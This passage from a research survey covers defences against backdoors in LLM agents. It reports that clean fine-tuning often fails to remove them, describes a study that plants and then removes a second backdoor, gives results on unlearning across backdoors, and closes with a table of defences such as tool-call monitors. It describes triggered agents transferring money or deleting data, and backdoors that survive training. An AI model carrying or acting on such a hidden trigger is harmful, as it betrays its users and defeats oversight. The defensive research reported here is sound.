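A buyer who suspects a backdoor may not be able to remove it with further training. In *BadAgent*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored operating-system and shopping agents on clean examples of the same tasks, but the attacks still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time for all three models they tested. Success rates were similar whether or not the defender knew which layers of the network the attacker had changed.

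*Your Agent Can Defend Itself* reports a similar result for a database agent, which still deleted rows in 93% of triggered tests after three training passes through 3,000 ordinary conversations. The likely reason is that these conversations rarely contained the trigger, as with the clean training games of BackdooRL's victims.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Defenders who know a backdoor's trigger can train the agent to ignore it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* tests a method for removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. Defenders install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the agent to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor.

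The experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters and four kinds of trigger: the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request, and a formal, bureaucratic style. Any trigger could go with any of seven harmful actions, such as transferring money or deleting a folder, but the two backdoors always had different triggers and different actions. The researchers also trained the agents to announce each trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", so they could measure separately whether an agent recognised a trigger and whether it acted on it.

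Installing the second backdoor was often enough to remove the first. Among the 100 pairs in which the second one took hold, the outcomes for the original were:

- **Erased:** 56.
- **Rerouted:** 19. The agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer took the old action. In 8 of these cases, it took the new backdoor's action at least half of the time.
- **Partly surviving:** 10.
- **Fully persistent:** 15.

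The original backdoor never fully persisted when both triggers came from the same family, such as two locations. This result may depend on the experimental design, because triggers in the same family shared an announcement phrase that the second round of training could overwrite. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase.

The researchers then trained agents to ignore the second trigger, either by carrying on with the user's task or by announcing the trigger and refusing the harmful action. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first method and 14 of 18 with the second. These runs mostly involved backdoors that had not fully persisted after the previous stage, so the results are weaker evidence about the most persistent ones.

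Backdoors were harder to remove when an agent had several. When the researchers planted two to four together, installing a new one erased only 36% of them. But after the agent was trained to ignore one of the original triggers, 52 of the 60 other backdoors also worked less than 5% of the time. Removing the network-address trigger helped least. In one case, a backdoor that transferred money in response to French requests still worked every time afterward.

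Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker had produced the training examples. When the researchers rebuilt five surviving backdoors with examples from a different model, the same treatment removed four of them.

An agent can still recognise a trigger after it stops taking the harmful action. Agents trained to refuse still announced the second trigger every time, as their training required. The researchers also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one agent's network after the agent had returned to normal behaviour. A user who sees only normal behaviour cannot tell whether such traces remain. A defender who never learns the original trigger cannot test directly whether the treatment worked.

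### Why removing one backdoor can remove another

Further training of any kind might make a model forget its backdoors. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this idea on language models that continue a text, not on agents. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and then removed one at a time. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, further training on data without triggers left the backdoors intact. Teaching the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed the effect of a trigger that switched it to French.

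Bouger and colleagues propose that this happens when removing either backdoor changes the network's internal activity in similar ways. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of other kinds. A hidden tool call that always runs the same command resembles a fixed sentence, so it might also survive. However, most of the backdoors in the agent experiments disappeared even though they too had fixed harmful actions, which gives some reason for optimism.

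### What each defence requires

| Defence | Access to the model | Access to logs | Knowledge of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | Can ask it further questions | Instruction, thoughts and actions | None |
| Tool-call monitor | None | Conversation and each call before it runs | Which kinds of call are dangerous |
| High-temperature sampling | Can run the weights | Calls made during the test | How to recognise the harmful call |
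| Weight audit | Weights, original model and training recipe | None | None |
| Clean fine-tuning | Can retrain the weights | None | None |
| Installing and removing a second backdoor | Can retrain the weights | None | None; the defender chooses the second trigger |

The experiments in *Kerkoporta* showed that tests of the model alone can miss a backdoor that depends on the harness, and Matsuoka warns of the same problem. Auditing or retraining the weights does nothing about a poisoned memory or plugin. A tool-call monitor could still catch the harmful call in those cases if the call passes through it before running.
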